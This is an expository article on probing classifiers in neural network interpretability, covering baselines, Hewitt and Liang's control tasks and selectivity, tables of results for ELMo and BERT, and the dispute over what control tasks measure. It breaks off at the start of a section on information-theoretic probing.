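# Control tasks and distractor sampling in probing experiments

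## What a probe's accuracy is compared with

Probing is a way of finding out what information a neural network holds. Each layer of the network turns the input into a list of numbers, called activations. People can't interpret these numbers by looking at them, so researchers train a second, much smaller model, the probe, to predict a chosen property from them, such as whether a word is a noun or whether a chess bishop is trapped. If the probe does well on examples it did not train on, they conclude that the activations carry information about the property. The method developed in the mid-2010s in work on language and image networks, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still count it among the most widely used tools for analysing what networks represent.

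A probe's accuracy means very little without another number to compare it with. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, supposes that an experiment gives 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. Several comparisons are possible, and most involve randomness: random guesses, random labels, random wrong options, or a network with random weights. They rule out different explanations for a good score, so a researcher who confuses them can read far too much into it.

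### How a probe works

Suppose the property is the type of chess piece that makes the best move (pawn, knight, bishop, rook, queen or king). A researcher collects thousands of positions and uses a strong chess engine to label each one. She runs every position through the network under study and saves the activations at one layer. For each position, the probe receives a vector of these activations, called the representation, or h. She fits the probe on some of the labelled positions (the training set) and measures its accuracy on the rest (the held-out set), because a probe can do well on its training examples by memorizing them.

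The network stays frozen throughout, and only the probe's own weights change. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers that one can place at many points in a network without influencing it. A linear probe computes

softmax(Ah + b)

where the matrix A holds one row of weights for each possible answer and b holds one offset for each. Every answer gets a score, which is a weighted sum of the activations plus the offset, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Fitting such a probe is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution.

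A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, puts a hidden layer between the activations and the output. With one hidden layer it computes softmax(W₂ g(W₁h)), where g sets negative numbers to zero. A linear probe can only add up evidence that is already there, one activation at a time, whereas an MLP can first combine activations into new features ("a knight here and an empty square there") and then score those. Because the MLP can do some of the computing itself, its accuracy is harder to interpret.

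### Where a high score can come from

Suppose the probe predicts the correct piece type in 87.8% of held-out positions. The representation may encode the piece type in a form the probe can simply read off, as the researcher hopes. The probe may instead have learned to work out the piece type from simpler information in the representation, in which case the score reflects the probe and its training data. Or the test questions may be so easy that a predictor with no access to the network could do nearly as well.

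Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, showed how much a probe can learn on its own. Their MLP probe predicted part-of-speech tags from the activations of the language model ELMo with 97.3% accuracy. They then replaced the real tags with random ones, giving each distinct word a fixed tag, and a probe of the same design reached 92.8%. ELMo could not have learned the random tags in training, so the probe must have identified each word from the activations and memorised its tag.

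In principle, a probe's accuracy can come entirely from what the probe itself learns. If no two chess positions produce the same activations at some layer, those activations determine the position completely. A big enough probe with enough training data could recover the board from them, apply the rules of chess, and even run a search to find the best move, without the network having computed that move. Hewitt and Liang make the point more generally. When a representation is a lossless encoding of the input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task on top of it.

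Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, turned this into a short proof about BERT, a language model that converts a sentence into one vector per word. Write S for the sentence, T for the property (say, a word's part of speech) and I(T; S) for the mutual information between them, meaning how much knowing S reduces uncertainty about T. Processing can lose information but never add any, so

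I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S)).

Suppose BERT never gives the same vectors to two different sentences. They call this assumption mild, because there are only countably many sentences and uncountably many vectors. Then BERT has an inverse that turns the vectors back into the sentence. Applying the inverse is also processing, so I(T; BERT(S)) ≥ I(T; S). The two quantities are therefore equal, which means BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about parts of speech as the sentence did, so a perfect probe would measure a fact about English rather than about BERT.

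Probing is useful because real probes are far from perfect. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with the same image file printed as a page of hexadecimal code. The code holds at least as much information as the photograph, but a person can quickly recognize the lion only in the photograph. Similarly, a probe's accuracy reflects how easily a property can be extracted with limited power and training data, more than whether the property is present. Accuracy therefore depends partly on the probe's power and is hard to interpret without a description of the probe.

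### Chance and the majority rate

The simplest comparison is with uniform chance, the accuracy of guessing each possible answer equally often. It is one divided by the number of answers, or 16.7% with six piece types.

Comparing a probe with uniform chance makes it look better than it is when some answers are more common than others. Suppose that in 1,000 held-out positions the best move is a pawn move 400 times, a knight move 200 times, and a move by each of the other four piece types 100 times. A probe that always answers "pawn" scores 40%. This is the majority rate, the share of the test set with the most common answer. A trained probe with 45% accuracy is 28 points above uniform chance (about 17% for six piece types) but only 5 points above the majority rate, which is the better baseline.

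Researchers can avoid a gap between chance and the majority rate by balancing the labels. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) used questions about sentences with two possible answers, each correct half the time, so chance and the majority rate were both 50%. Even then, beating the majority rate shows only that the probe picked up some information about individual examples, not where that information came from.

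### Random answers in two different places

Random answers enter probing experiments in two ways, and the word "random" hides how different they are.

Control labels test the probe by replacing the answers it trains on with arbitrary labels that there is no reason to expect the network to encode. If the probe can learn these too, a high score on the real labels is weak evidence about the network. Distractors are wrong options that the probe must score below the true answer. The choice of distractors determines how hard the question is but doesn't change the true answer.

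*Cosine Misleads* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, trained probes to read the answer letter to four-option questions, where chance is 25%. As a control, it assigned each question a fixed random letter from A to D and retrained the probes on these control labels. Changing the distractors would instead have meant keeping the correct letters and replacing the three wrong options. Less plausible wrong options would have made the questions easier, while chance stayed at 25%.

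At the hidden state from which the model produces its answer, accuracy on the real letters was more than 25 points higher than accuracy on the random letters in all five versions of the model they tested. How impressive this is depends on whether the test repeats questions from training, because memorising a random label only helps a probe if the item it was assigned to appears again. Words do reappear, and *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) gives this as the reason why a control probe for word labels can score high on held-out text. But if every held-out question is new, the control score will be near 25% however powerful the probe is, and subtracting it amounts to subtracting chance.

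Suppose a probe must pick the best chess move out of four. If the three distractors are illegal moves, the probe can succeed by detecting only legality, which wouldn't work if all four moves were legal. The same probe on the same network could therefore score very well on the first test and only moderately on the second, and no control labels would explain the difference.

### Three more baselines

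Three other comparisons keep the real answers but change what the probe is given. The untrained-network baseline trains the same probe on activations from a randomly initialised copy of the network, to test whether the probe could have learned the task from a random transformation of the input. The input-only baseline trains a probe on the network's raw input, such as the board, to test whether the questions are easy enough, or the probe strong enough, that the probe does as well without the network's layers. The answer-only baseline scores the options without the activations, to test whether the options alone reveal the answer.

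Probes on untrained networks can be nearly as accurate as probes on trained ones. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, probed LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text word by word, on part-of-speech tagging and on supertagging, which gives each word one of 1,327 detailed grammatical categories. The untrained network came within 3 points of the best trained one on parts of speech and within 8 on supertags. Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe was recognising neighbouring words and memorising which combinations went with which tags. In support of this, they found that the untrained network fell below every trained one when they cut the probe's training data to 1%, and that its activations were better than any trained network's for identifying neighbouring words.

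In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network inside Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine. They trained a probe to predict the move the current player will make after the opponent's reply. The probe was right 92% of the time, against about 15% for the same probe on a randomly initialised copy of the network. A gap that wide is hard to explain if the probe computed the moves by itself.

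An input-only baseline can be far more accurate than chance. In supertagging, guessing uniformly among 1,327 categories gives an accuracy below 0.1%, but a lookup table that assigns each word its most common category in the training set, ignoring the rest of the sentence, gets 71.6%. A probe with 75% accuracy would be far above chance but only 3.4 percentage points above the table. Word identity is even more informative in part-of-speech tagging. Pimentel and colleagues estimate that, in English, knowing the word alone removes about four fifths of the uncertainty about its tag.

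Probes can also exploit cues other than words. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching, which copies activations from one run of a network into another, will succeed with a given hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting where a state came from. *Excess Separability* (2026), which studies how to detect whether test questions have leaked into a model's training data, addresses a similar problem. It includes among its baselines the strongest classifier that anyone can build from surface differences between the two sets of questions.

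*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) uses the input as a baseline for probes of a program that learned chess by playing itself. Linear probes predicted many human chess concepts more accurately from the network's activations than from its input, and McGrath and colleagues took this as a sign that the network computes the relevant information. This inference is reasonable, but it also needs an untrained baseline, because random layers can make a property easier to read than it was in the raw input. Alain and Bengio found that the layers of an untrained network cut a linear probe's error from 8% to 2% on a standard set of handwritten digits. McGrath and colleagues address this well, since they ran their probes from initialisation to the end of training and could see when each concept emerged.

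The answer-only baseline matters most when the correct answers and distractors come from different sources. Chess notation marks a capture with an "x" and a check with a "+". If the correct answers are winning moves from tactical puzzles and the distractors are random legal moves, a scorer that always picks the option with the most of these symbols may beat chance without any information about the board. Language researchers call such cues annotation artefacts, and Ravichander and colleagues list them among the reasons a dataset can represent its task poorly.

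### Available does not mean used

A probe that passes all these checks shows that information about the property is available at a certain layer, but not that the network uses it. Later layers may ignore it, as in Barez and colleagues' example of "leftover" information from earlier processing.

Ravichander and colleagues demonstrated this with a task designed to make the property useless. They trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences whose main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help. They then probed the networks for tense on other sentences. For one typical network, the probe scored 82.8%, against a majority rate of 50%. For a network trained on the same amount of ordinary, mixed-tense data, the probe scored 82.9%. The probes could not have reached these scores by memorising verbs, because no target verb appeared in both the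 training set and the test set.

Much of the information came from the word vectors that the networks started with. When the networks started with random word vectors instead and trained on the ordinary data, probe accuracy for the same design fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. That is still above 50%, so the networks seem to acquire some of the information as a by-product of training on something else.

To show that a network uses a property, a researcher has to interfere with the network. Belinkov reviews experiments that erased a property from a network's representations and then measured the network's performance on its own task. Erasing a property that a probe predicted accurately did not reliably cause a large drop in performance. Besides training a probe, Jenner and colleagues took puzzles that Leela solves and patched in activations from a slightly altered position, one square at a time. Patching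 the square where the player's second move will land lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average in the tenth layer, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the squares with no special role averaged 0.55.

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) applies the same look-ahead probe, with the same untrained baseline, to puzzles in which the network chooses the wrong first move. If a probe can read the winning continuation there, the information was available to the network even though it played a different move.

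## Building a control task and using it to choose a probe

Hewitt and Liang used random tags to show that a part-of-speech probe can score well just by recognising words and memorising a tag for each. Stanford NLP's *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a blog post that accompanies their paper, illustrates the problem with an invented language. Its words fall into three classes, Q, R and S, but the network turns each word into one of two symbols, M or N. A probe given only the symbols can't separate class R from class S, and its errors show that the network doesn't distinguish them. If the activations also carry the identity of each word, however, the probe can memorise which words belong to R and which to S, and the researcher then wrongly concludes that the network distinguishes the two classes.

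A control task measures how well a probe can memorise words in this way. Barez and colleagues still present it as a baseline for probe accuracy in their 2026 review, and recent studies of much larger models closely follow the 2019 method.

### The procedure

The method relies on the difference between a word type, which is a distinct word in the vocabulary, and a token, which is one occurrence of it. "The dog saw the cat" has five tokens but four word types. Hewitt and Liang build a control task for part-of-speech tagging as follows.

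1. Keep the inputs and the set of possible answers. The control task has the same sentences, the same activations and the same 45 tags as the real task.
2. Draw a random behaviour C(v) for each word type v in the vocabulary. In tagging, C(v) is simply one of the 45 tags.
3. Label every token according to its type, in the training set and the held-out set alike. The sentence x₁, x₂, ..., x_T receives the labels C(x₁), C(x₂), ..., C(x_T), whatever the words mean in context.
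4. Train a fresh probe of the same design on these labels and measure its held-out accuracy.
5. Subtract this from the accuracy on the real tags. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

Knowing one word's label doesn't help predict another's. But every token of a word has the same label, so the probe can still learn which label goes with each word.

In step 4, "the same design" should include how the probe trains. Hewitt and Liang halve the learning rate whenever a pass through the training data brings no improvement on the development set, and stop after four such passes in a row. Each probe trains until it stops improving, up to a limit of 100,000 steps. *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories* (2023) instead gives the control probe as many update steps as the real probe took. Arbitrary labels for thousands of words may well take longer to learn than parts of speech,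 so this rule can stop the control probe early and make the real one look more selective. The rule measures how much a probe memorises in a fixed training time, which is reasonable to want to know, but it doesn't measure the most the probe could memorise.

### An example by hand

This example uses a language with three tags (noun, verb and determiner) and a training text of three sentences: "the dogs run", "the run tires dogs" and "dogs like cats". Of the ten tokens, five are nouns, three are verbs and two are determiners. The held-out text is "the dogs like the birds".

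To make the control task, a researcher spins a wheel once for each word type. Half of the wheel is marked noun, 30% verb and 20% determiner. Suppose that she gets these results:

| Word type | Tokens in training | Real tags in training | Control tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 2 | determiner | noun |
| dogs | 3 | noun | verb |
| run | 2 | verb, noun | noun |
| tires | 1 | verb | determiner |
| like | 1 | verb | determiner |
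| cats | 1 | noun | noun |
| birds | 0 | none | verb |

"The dogs run" now has the labels noun, verb, noun, and the held-out sentence has the labels noun, verb, determiner, noun, verb. "Cats" keeps its real tag by chance, which is harmless. "Run" is a verb in one training sentence and a noun in another, but its control tag is noun both times. Pimentel and colleagues object to this loss of ambiguity. Without the ambiguity, a probe that only memorises words can also do better on the control task than on the real one, where some words need context.

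Suppose the probe tags all five held-out tokens correctly on the real task. On the control task, it tags "dogs" and both tokens of "the" correctly, but it has not retained the label for "like", which it saw only once, and can only guess at "birds". If it gets both wrong, its control accuracy is 60% and its selectivity is 100 − 60 = 40 percentage points.

### Why the labels follow the real tag frequencies

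The wheel had unequal parts because Hewitt and Liang draw control tags in proportion to the frequencies of the real tags. They say the exact distribution isn't crucial, but matching the frequencies avoids a misleading gap. In a long text with the toy language's tag frequencies, a useless probe that ignores the activations and always predicts "noun" would score 50% on the real task. If the researcher had drawn the control tags with equal probability, the probe would score about 33% on the control task and appear to have a selectivity of 17 points.

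With matched frequencies, the expected gap is zero. Let f(v) be the share of tokens that belong to word type v, and p(y) the share of tokens whose real tag is y. Each type receives the control tag y with probability p(y), so the expected share of tokens with that control tag is

Σ f(v) p(y) = p(y),

where the sum runs over all word types and the shares f(v) add up to one.

This holds on average over many draws, but a single draw can give very different proportions because one common word may account for a large part of the text. In the toy example, the control tags matched the real proportions exactly, but if "dogs" had been assigned determiner instead of verb, half of the training tokens would have been determiners and none would have been verbs. It is therefore worth checking the majority rate of both the control task and the real one.

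Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, built a control task for a part-of-speech dataset in the same way. They drew a tag for each distinct word from the dataset's own tag distribution, then relabelled the training, validation and test sets with these tags.

### The highest possible control accuracy

Even a perfect memoriser can't expect to reach 100% on a control task if the held-out text contains new words. Let s be the share of held-out tokens whose word type also occurs in the training set, and let c be the probability of guessing an unfamiliar word's label. A perfect memoriser gets every familiar token right and a fraction c of the others, so its expected accuracy is

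s + (1 − s)c.

No probe can do better on average, since the labels of unfamiliar words are independent of everything in the training set. Pimentel and colleagues point out that a lookup table reaches this ceiling without any learned weights. It returns the training label for a familiar word and the most common training label for any other, so the best c is the frequency of the most common label. In the toy example, s is 4/5 and c is 1/2, which gives a ceiling of 90%. The lookup table would score 80% there, because "birds" was randomly assigned verb and the table would predict noun.

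Because of the ceiling on control accuracy, selectivities from corpora with different shares of new words aren't comparable. Suppose a probe memorises perfectly and scores 97% on the real tags of two corpora, and the most common label covers 15% of tokens in each. If 98% of the held-out tokens in one corpus are familiar, the control accuracy is 98.3% and the selectivity is −1.3 points. If only 80% are familiar in the other, the control accuracy is 83% and the selectivity is 14 points, even though the probe memorises equally well in both.

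If s is zero, the ceiling is c, so a control task is uninformative when every held-out item is new. This happens in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which studies how language models count the letters in a word. Each probe predicts how often one particular letter occurs, and no word in its test set appears in its training set. The paper argues that control tasks don't apply to this setting, and the formula supports that claim.

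Control tasks are also hard to interpret when words do recur but each word always has the same correct answer in the real task. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) probed 25 language models of up to 8 billion parameters for a word's inflection, such as plural or past tense, and its lexeme, or base word (the lexeme of "walked" is "walk"). In BERT Base, a linear probe's selectivity at the five depths they tabulate was between 35 and 61 points for inflection, but only between 9 and 13 points for lexemes. Averaged over models, lexeme selectivity stayed close to zero.

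Li and Subramani conclude that surface correlations drive most of the probes' success on lexemes. They may be right, but low selectivity is weak evidence for this. A lookup table from word forms to lexemes would solve nearly the whole real task, just as a lookup table solves the control task. A probe that recognises words well will therefore do well on both and have low selectivity, even if the network represents lexemes clearly.

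### A control task for pairs of words

Some probes predict a relation between two words, so a random tag isn't a sensible control for them. Hewitt and Liang's second task comes from dependency grammar, which links every word in a sentence except one, the root, to a parent word. In "the dogs chased a cat", the parent of "the" is "dogs", the parent of both "dogs" and "cat" is "chased", and the parent of "a" is "cat". The probe receives the activations for the whole sentence and for one chosen word, and outputs the position of that word's parent. Hewitt and Liang score each word separately, don't require the answers to form a tree, and leave out the root.

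The possible answers in a sentence of T words are the positions 1 to T, so they vary with sentence length. A word type that always had to attach to position 14 would have no valid answer in a five-word sentence. Hewitt and Liang therefore choose with equal probability among three behaviours that work at any length: attach to self, attach to the first word, or attach to the last word.

Suppose "the" is randomly assigned last, "dogs" first, "a" self and "cat" last. In the example sentence, the real parents of these four words are at positions 2, 3, 5 and 3, and their control parents are at positions 5, 1, 4 and 5. Because "cat" is the last word, last and self give it the same control parent.

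The simplest probe for this task is bilinear. It gives each candidate parent j of word i a score of

h_jᵀ A h_i

plus an offset, where h_i and h_j are the two words' vectors and A is a matrix of learned weights, and then applies a softmax over the sentence. An MLP probe joins the two vectors and passes them through a hidden layer to get the score.

This control task may well be easier than the real one. To find a real parent, a probe has to take the grammar of the sentence into account, and a word's parent can be next to it in one sentence and ten words away in another. In the control task, the probe only needs to identify the word, apply whichever of three rules was assigned to it, and find a position that is probably easy to spot, since the last token of a newspaper sentence, for example, is usually a full stop. The probe also has less to memorise. Choosing one of three rules takes at most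 log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits per word type, compared with up to 5.5 bits for one of 45 tags.

The answer frequencies also differ between the control task and the real dependency task, though they match in tagging. A third of the word types attach to themselves in the control task, but no word is its own parent in a real dependency tree. Low or negative selectivity on this task can therefore mean that the control is easy, so it doesn't show that the network lacks information about syntax.

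### How selective the probes of ELMo were

Hewitt and Liang ran both tasks on ELMo, which dates from 2018 and reads text with recurrent networks. They used the Penn Treebank, a hand-annotated corpus, and trained the probes on 39,832 sentences. ELMo is long out of date, so its numbers matter now mainly as a demonstration of the method. These are the results for part-of-speech tagging on the first recurrent layer, in percent:

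| Probe | Setting | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | default | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear | dropout 0.4 | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| Linear | rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | default | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | dropout 0.4 | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | hidden size 10 | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| MLP, two hidden layers | default | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
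| MLP, two hidden layers | dropout 0.4 | 97.4 | 94.1 | 3.4 |
| MLP, two hidden layers | hidden size 10 | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 |

All nine probes score within half a point of each other on the real tags, so accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer one, but their control accuracies range from 64.0% to 94.1%. With default settings, switching from a linear probe to an MLP with one hidden layer raises accuracy by 0.1 points and lowers selectivity by 21.5 points. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the MLP's tiny advantage may come from its greater ability to learn the task on its own, and they recommend caution with such probes. A linear probe with a control accuracy of 71.2% has also memorised a lot.

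Li and Subramani found the same tendency in modern models. On average, MLP probes were less selective than linear probes for both inflection and lexemes, even though MLPs were slightly more accurate on lexemes. For Turkish, however, the MLP was more selective in several model families, so linear probes aren't always the better choice.

For dependency edges, the selectivities on the same ELMo layer were much lower:

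| Probe | Setting | Real parents | Control parents | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | default | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Bilinear | dropout 0.4 | 90.4 | 73.7 | 16.7 |
| Bilinear | weight decay 0.01 | 91.0 | 83.1 | 7.9 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | default | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | dropout 0.4 | 93.8 | 93.1 | 0.7 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | weight decay 0.1 | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |
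| MLP, two hidden layers | default | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |
| MLP, two hidden layers | dropout 0.4 | 94.7 | 93.5 | 1.3 |
| MLP, two hidden layers | hidden size 50 | 92.8 | 89.8 | 3.0 |

Hewitt and Liang write that the bilinear probe's default selectivity is 16.7, but their table gives 16.7 for the version with dropout and 6.6 for the default. The higher figure makes the bilinear probe look far more selective than the default MLPs, when its actual lead over them is between 5 and 7 points.

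The choice of probe is harder here than in tagging, because the more powerful probes are more accurate. Even after Hewitt and Liang tuned each probe for selectivity, the MLP with two hidden layers reached 92.8% accuracy, compared with 91.0% for the bilinear probe. They infer that a bilinear function can't extract everything ELMo encodes about syntactic trees, and they accept that a researcher might choose an MLP for this reason and then tune it to be as selective as possible.

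### Making a probe more selective

Most ways of restricting a probe are meant to stop it from overfitting, which means doing much better on its training data than on new data. Hewitt and Liang found that preventing overfitting isn't enough to make a probe selective. Words recur, so a probe that has memorised a label for "dogs" will label that word correctly in every new sentence. Memorising word types therefore creates no gap between training and held-out accuracy, and a method that aims to close that gap may not prevent the memorisation.

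Limiting the size of the probe worked best for tagging. In an MLP, this means using a small hidden layer. In a linear probe, Hewitt and Liang replace the weight matrix A with a product LR, in which R compresses the activations to a few numbers and L turns those numbers into 45 scores. The rank is how many numbers R produces. They tried 2, 4, 10 and 45 for tagging, and the default was 1,000. With a rank or hidden size of 10, the probe has to represent each word with ten numbers, which is enough to distinguish parts of speech but makes it hard to fit thousands of unrelated labels. Accuracy on the real tags fell by at most 0.2 points, while control accuracy fell by 7.2 points for the linear probe and 12.2 for the MLP with one hidden layer.

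These two small probes make an instructive pair. The rank-10 linear probe and the MLP with ten hidden units have weight matrices of identical shapes, and apart from offsets they differ only in that the MLP sets negative values in its hidden layer to zero. This one step raises control accuracy from 64.0% to 80.6% and real accuracy by just 0.2 points. The number of weights is therefore a poor guide to how much a probe can memorise. (One sentence in the paper gives the MLP's hidden size as 45, but the caption of the results table and the blog post both give 10.)

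Dropout was the most popular restriction on probes at the time. It sets random values to zero at each training step so that the probe can't depend too heavily on any one of them. In tagging, it raised the linear probe's selectivity from 26.0 to 29.8 but slightly lowered that of both MLPs, and no dropout rate from 0.2 to 0.8 reliably produced MLPs that were both accurate and selective. This may be because a probe with 1,000 hidden units has room to store each label several times. On dependency edges, however, dropout helped the bilinear probe a great deal. It gave a selectivity of 16.7, much higher than the weight decay that Hewitt and Liang eventually picked for that probe, with a loss of only 0.6 points of accuracy.

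Weight decay penalises large weights in proportion to their squares. With the right strength, it produced accurate and selective probes, especially for dependency edges, where it raised the selectivity of the MLP with one hidden layer from −0.7 to 6.2 while accuracy fell by 1.8 points. The right strength wasn't obvious beforehand. Hewitt and Liang tried values from 0.01 to 10 and chose 0.01 for the bilinear probe and 0.1 for the MLP.

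Reducing the training data to 4,000 or 400 sentences made tagging probes more selective. Hewitt and Liang expected this, because a probe can learn a general rule from fewer examples than it needs to memorise words one by one. But part of the gain is automatic, because a smaller training set contains fewer word types, so more of the held-out tokens are unseen and the ceiling on control accuracy drops. If 400 sentences covered 80% of the held-out tokens and the most common label had a share of 15%, control accuracy couldn't exceed about 83%, even if the probe memorised every training word. Working out how much of the gain is due to the probe would require comparing its control accuracy with the new ceiling. For dependency edges, the smaller training sets simply made the probe much less accurate on the real task.

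Early stopping ends training after a fixed number of steps. Hewitt and Liang lowered the limit from 100,000 steps to as few as 1,500. This had little effect on selectivity in tagging, though it improved the MLPs on dependency edges.

Hewitt and Liang picked the settings of their tuned probes by hand, using selectivity, and they report accuracy on the development set rather than a separate test set, so the tuned figures may be slightly inflated. Any inflation would be much too small to explain a gain from 4.5 to 16.6, but it could matter for a small gain such as 6.6 to 7.9.

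A more selective probe may also make different mistakes. Hewitt and Liang trained ten linear probes and ten MLPs with one hidden layer on the real tags and compared their errors. The MLPs were better at telling nouns from adjectives in phrases such as "Pizza rental equipment". The linear probes were considerably better at recognising singular proper nouns. In company names like "Environmental Systems Co." and "Cara Operations Co.", the MLPs often tagged "Systems" and "Operations" as plural proper nouns, although they are labelled singular in the corpus. Hewitt and Liang suspect, but didn't test, that an MLP detects signs of plurality and of a proper name separately and then combines them, which a linear probe is less able to do. If so, the mistake comes from the probe, and a researcher who saw only its output might attribute it to ELMo.

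### Comparing layers

Researchers often probe every layer of a network and conclude that the layer with the highest accuracy represents a property best. Several studies had found that part-of-speech probes do better on ELMo's first recurrent layer than on its second. Hewitt and Liang offered another explanation, which is that the first layer is closer to the input, so a probe may more easily identify individual words there and use them to predict the tags.

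They compared both layers with an untrained contextualiser, a recurrent network with random weights that receives the same word vectors as ELMo's first layer. It can mix information from neighbouring words but has learned nothing about how words fit together. All probes had default settings:

| Activations | Linear: real tags | Linear: selectivity | MLP: real tags | MLP: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
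| Untrained contextualiser | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

A linear probe is 0.6 points more accurate on layer 1 than on layer 2, but 5.4 points less selective. Its control accuracy is 71.2% on layer 1 and 65.2% on layer 2, so words are easier to recognise in layer 1. This may explain the small difference in accuracy on the real tags.

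An MLP probe is slightly more accurate at part-of-speech tagging on the untrained contextualiser than on ELMo's second layer (97.1% against 97.0%), but its control accuracy is also higher on the untrained contextualiser (95.5% against 88.2%). Hewitt and Liang argue that a probe on layer 2 has less access to word identity and must make up for it with grammatical information that ELMo acquired in training. The similar tagging accuracies therefore don't show that layer 2 has learned nothing about parts of speech.

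This is plausible, though "must" is too strong. A probe that can recall random labels for 88% of tokens still recognises most words, and predicting the real tags takes less precision. For instance, an English word that ends in "-ly" is likely to be an adverb, so a probe could often find the tag without identifying the exact word. Control accuracy measures how well a probe can use word identity when nothing else will help, not how much it used word identity to learn the real tags.

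The higher selectivity of layer 2 doesn't prove that parts of speech are encoded more clearly there either. If both layers encoded them equally clearly but layer 2 encoded word identity less clearly, selectivity would still be higher in layer 2. Stanford NLP's post says the result "merely reopens the question" of why probes do better on layer 1. Testing the probe on words absent from its training data would help answer that question, because memorised words would be useless there. If layer 1 still did better, word identity couldn't be the whole explanation.

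Hewitt and Liang write that layer 2 is more selective for every probe on both tasks, but in their table the bilinear dependency probe has a selectivity of 6.7 on layer 1 and 6.2 on layer 2. Its accuracy on real parents falls from 89.7% to 84.5%, and its control accuracy falls by nearly as much, from 83.0% to 78.3%. Selectivity is therefore no reason to prefer layer 2 for this probe. On the untrained contextualiser, selectivity is −4.3 for the bilinear probe and −9.0 for the MLP, so random attachments are easier to learn than real ones. Accuracy on real parents is much lower there than on layer 1 (79.9% against 89.7% for the bilinear probe), and this difference alone suggests that training taught ELMo something about syntax.

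Later experiments confirm that random labels become harder to learn in deeper layers. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) repeated the tagging comparison and added layer 0, the word vectors that ELMo computes before using context. For an MLP with two hidden layers of 500 units, control accuracy fell from 96.2% at layer 0 to 92.1% at layer 1 and 86.5% at layer 2. Accuracy on the real tags was 93.5%, 97.8% and 97.1%. The probe therefore learned random tags better than real ones at layer 0. This makes sense because a vector without context identifies the word almost perfectly but doesn't show whether "run" is a noun or a verb in a given sentence.

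BERT Base shows a larger change of the same kind in Li and Subramani's results for inflection. A linear probe's accuracy is nearly the same at the bottom (93.4%) and top (95.1%) of the network, but its selectivity rises from 34.8 to 60.9 points. Almost all of this rise comes from control accuracy, which falls from 58.6% to 34.2% as words become harder to recognise.

A graph of selectivity by layer can therefore mislead if it appears without the two accuracies used to calculate selectivity. Aduah and Meyer plot selectivity for seven language models and six African languages. In general, it is low in the early layers, rises through the middle ones, peaks in the deeper ones and dips slightly at the end. They take this as evidence that syntactic information is concentrated in the middle to late layers. They may be right, but selectivity would rise in a similar way because word identity fades,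 even if syntactic information were spread evenly.

Word identity was easiest to recover from an untrained network for ELMo, but this doesn't hold for every model. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), control accuracy dropped substantially for all three probing methods when a model with random weights replaced the trained one. Because control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe, a researcher choosing between probes should compare their selectivity on the same activations, as Hewitt and Liang did when they settled on a rank of 10.

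## Disputes over selectivity and the measures proposed in its place

A year after Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks, Pimentel and colleagues argued against using them. They agreed that a probe needs a baseline, but thought that random labels were the wrong one and that probes shouldn't be penalised for memorising. Later experiments raised another problem, that control accuracy depends on the network as well as the probe. The dispute led to several other metrics, which measure different things from selectivity.

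### The objection to control tasks

"Love" is a noun in "love is blind" and a verb in "they love chess", so a part-of-speech probe needs information from the rest of the sentence. In a control task, "love" has the same randomly assigned tag in every sentence. Pimentel and colleagues argue that this makes the control task trivial and unlike natural language, since no probe can beat a lookup table that ignores context. A probe's score on such a task may be weak evidence of how it would learn a task in which context matters.

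Pimentel and colleagues also question why memorisation should count against a probe. Memorising words is a large part of knowing a language, and a researcher who maximises selectivity will pick probes that are bad at it. Hewitt and Liang had given the example of MLPs that mistagged company names. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the more accurate probe makes fewer mistakes overall, so it should mislead researchers less often. This argument is weak in this case, because the MLP tagged only one more word in a thousand correctly than the linear probe did.

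The lookup-table objection is correct, but it doesn't make control tasks useless. Hewitt and Liang wanted to measure how well a probe can attach labels to words, and a task that requires nothing else is a reasonable way to do that. The objection is stronger against treating selectivity as a goal in itself, because a probe can become more selective just by getting worse at something the real task also needs.

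### Probing as measuring information

The deeper disagreement is about what probing is for. Pimentel and colleagues define its goal as estimating the mutual information between a property T and a representation R:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

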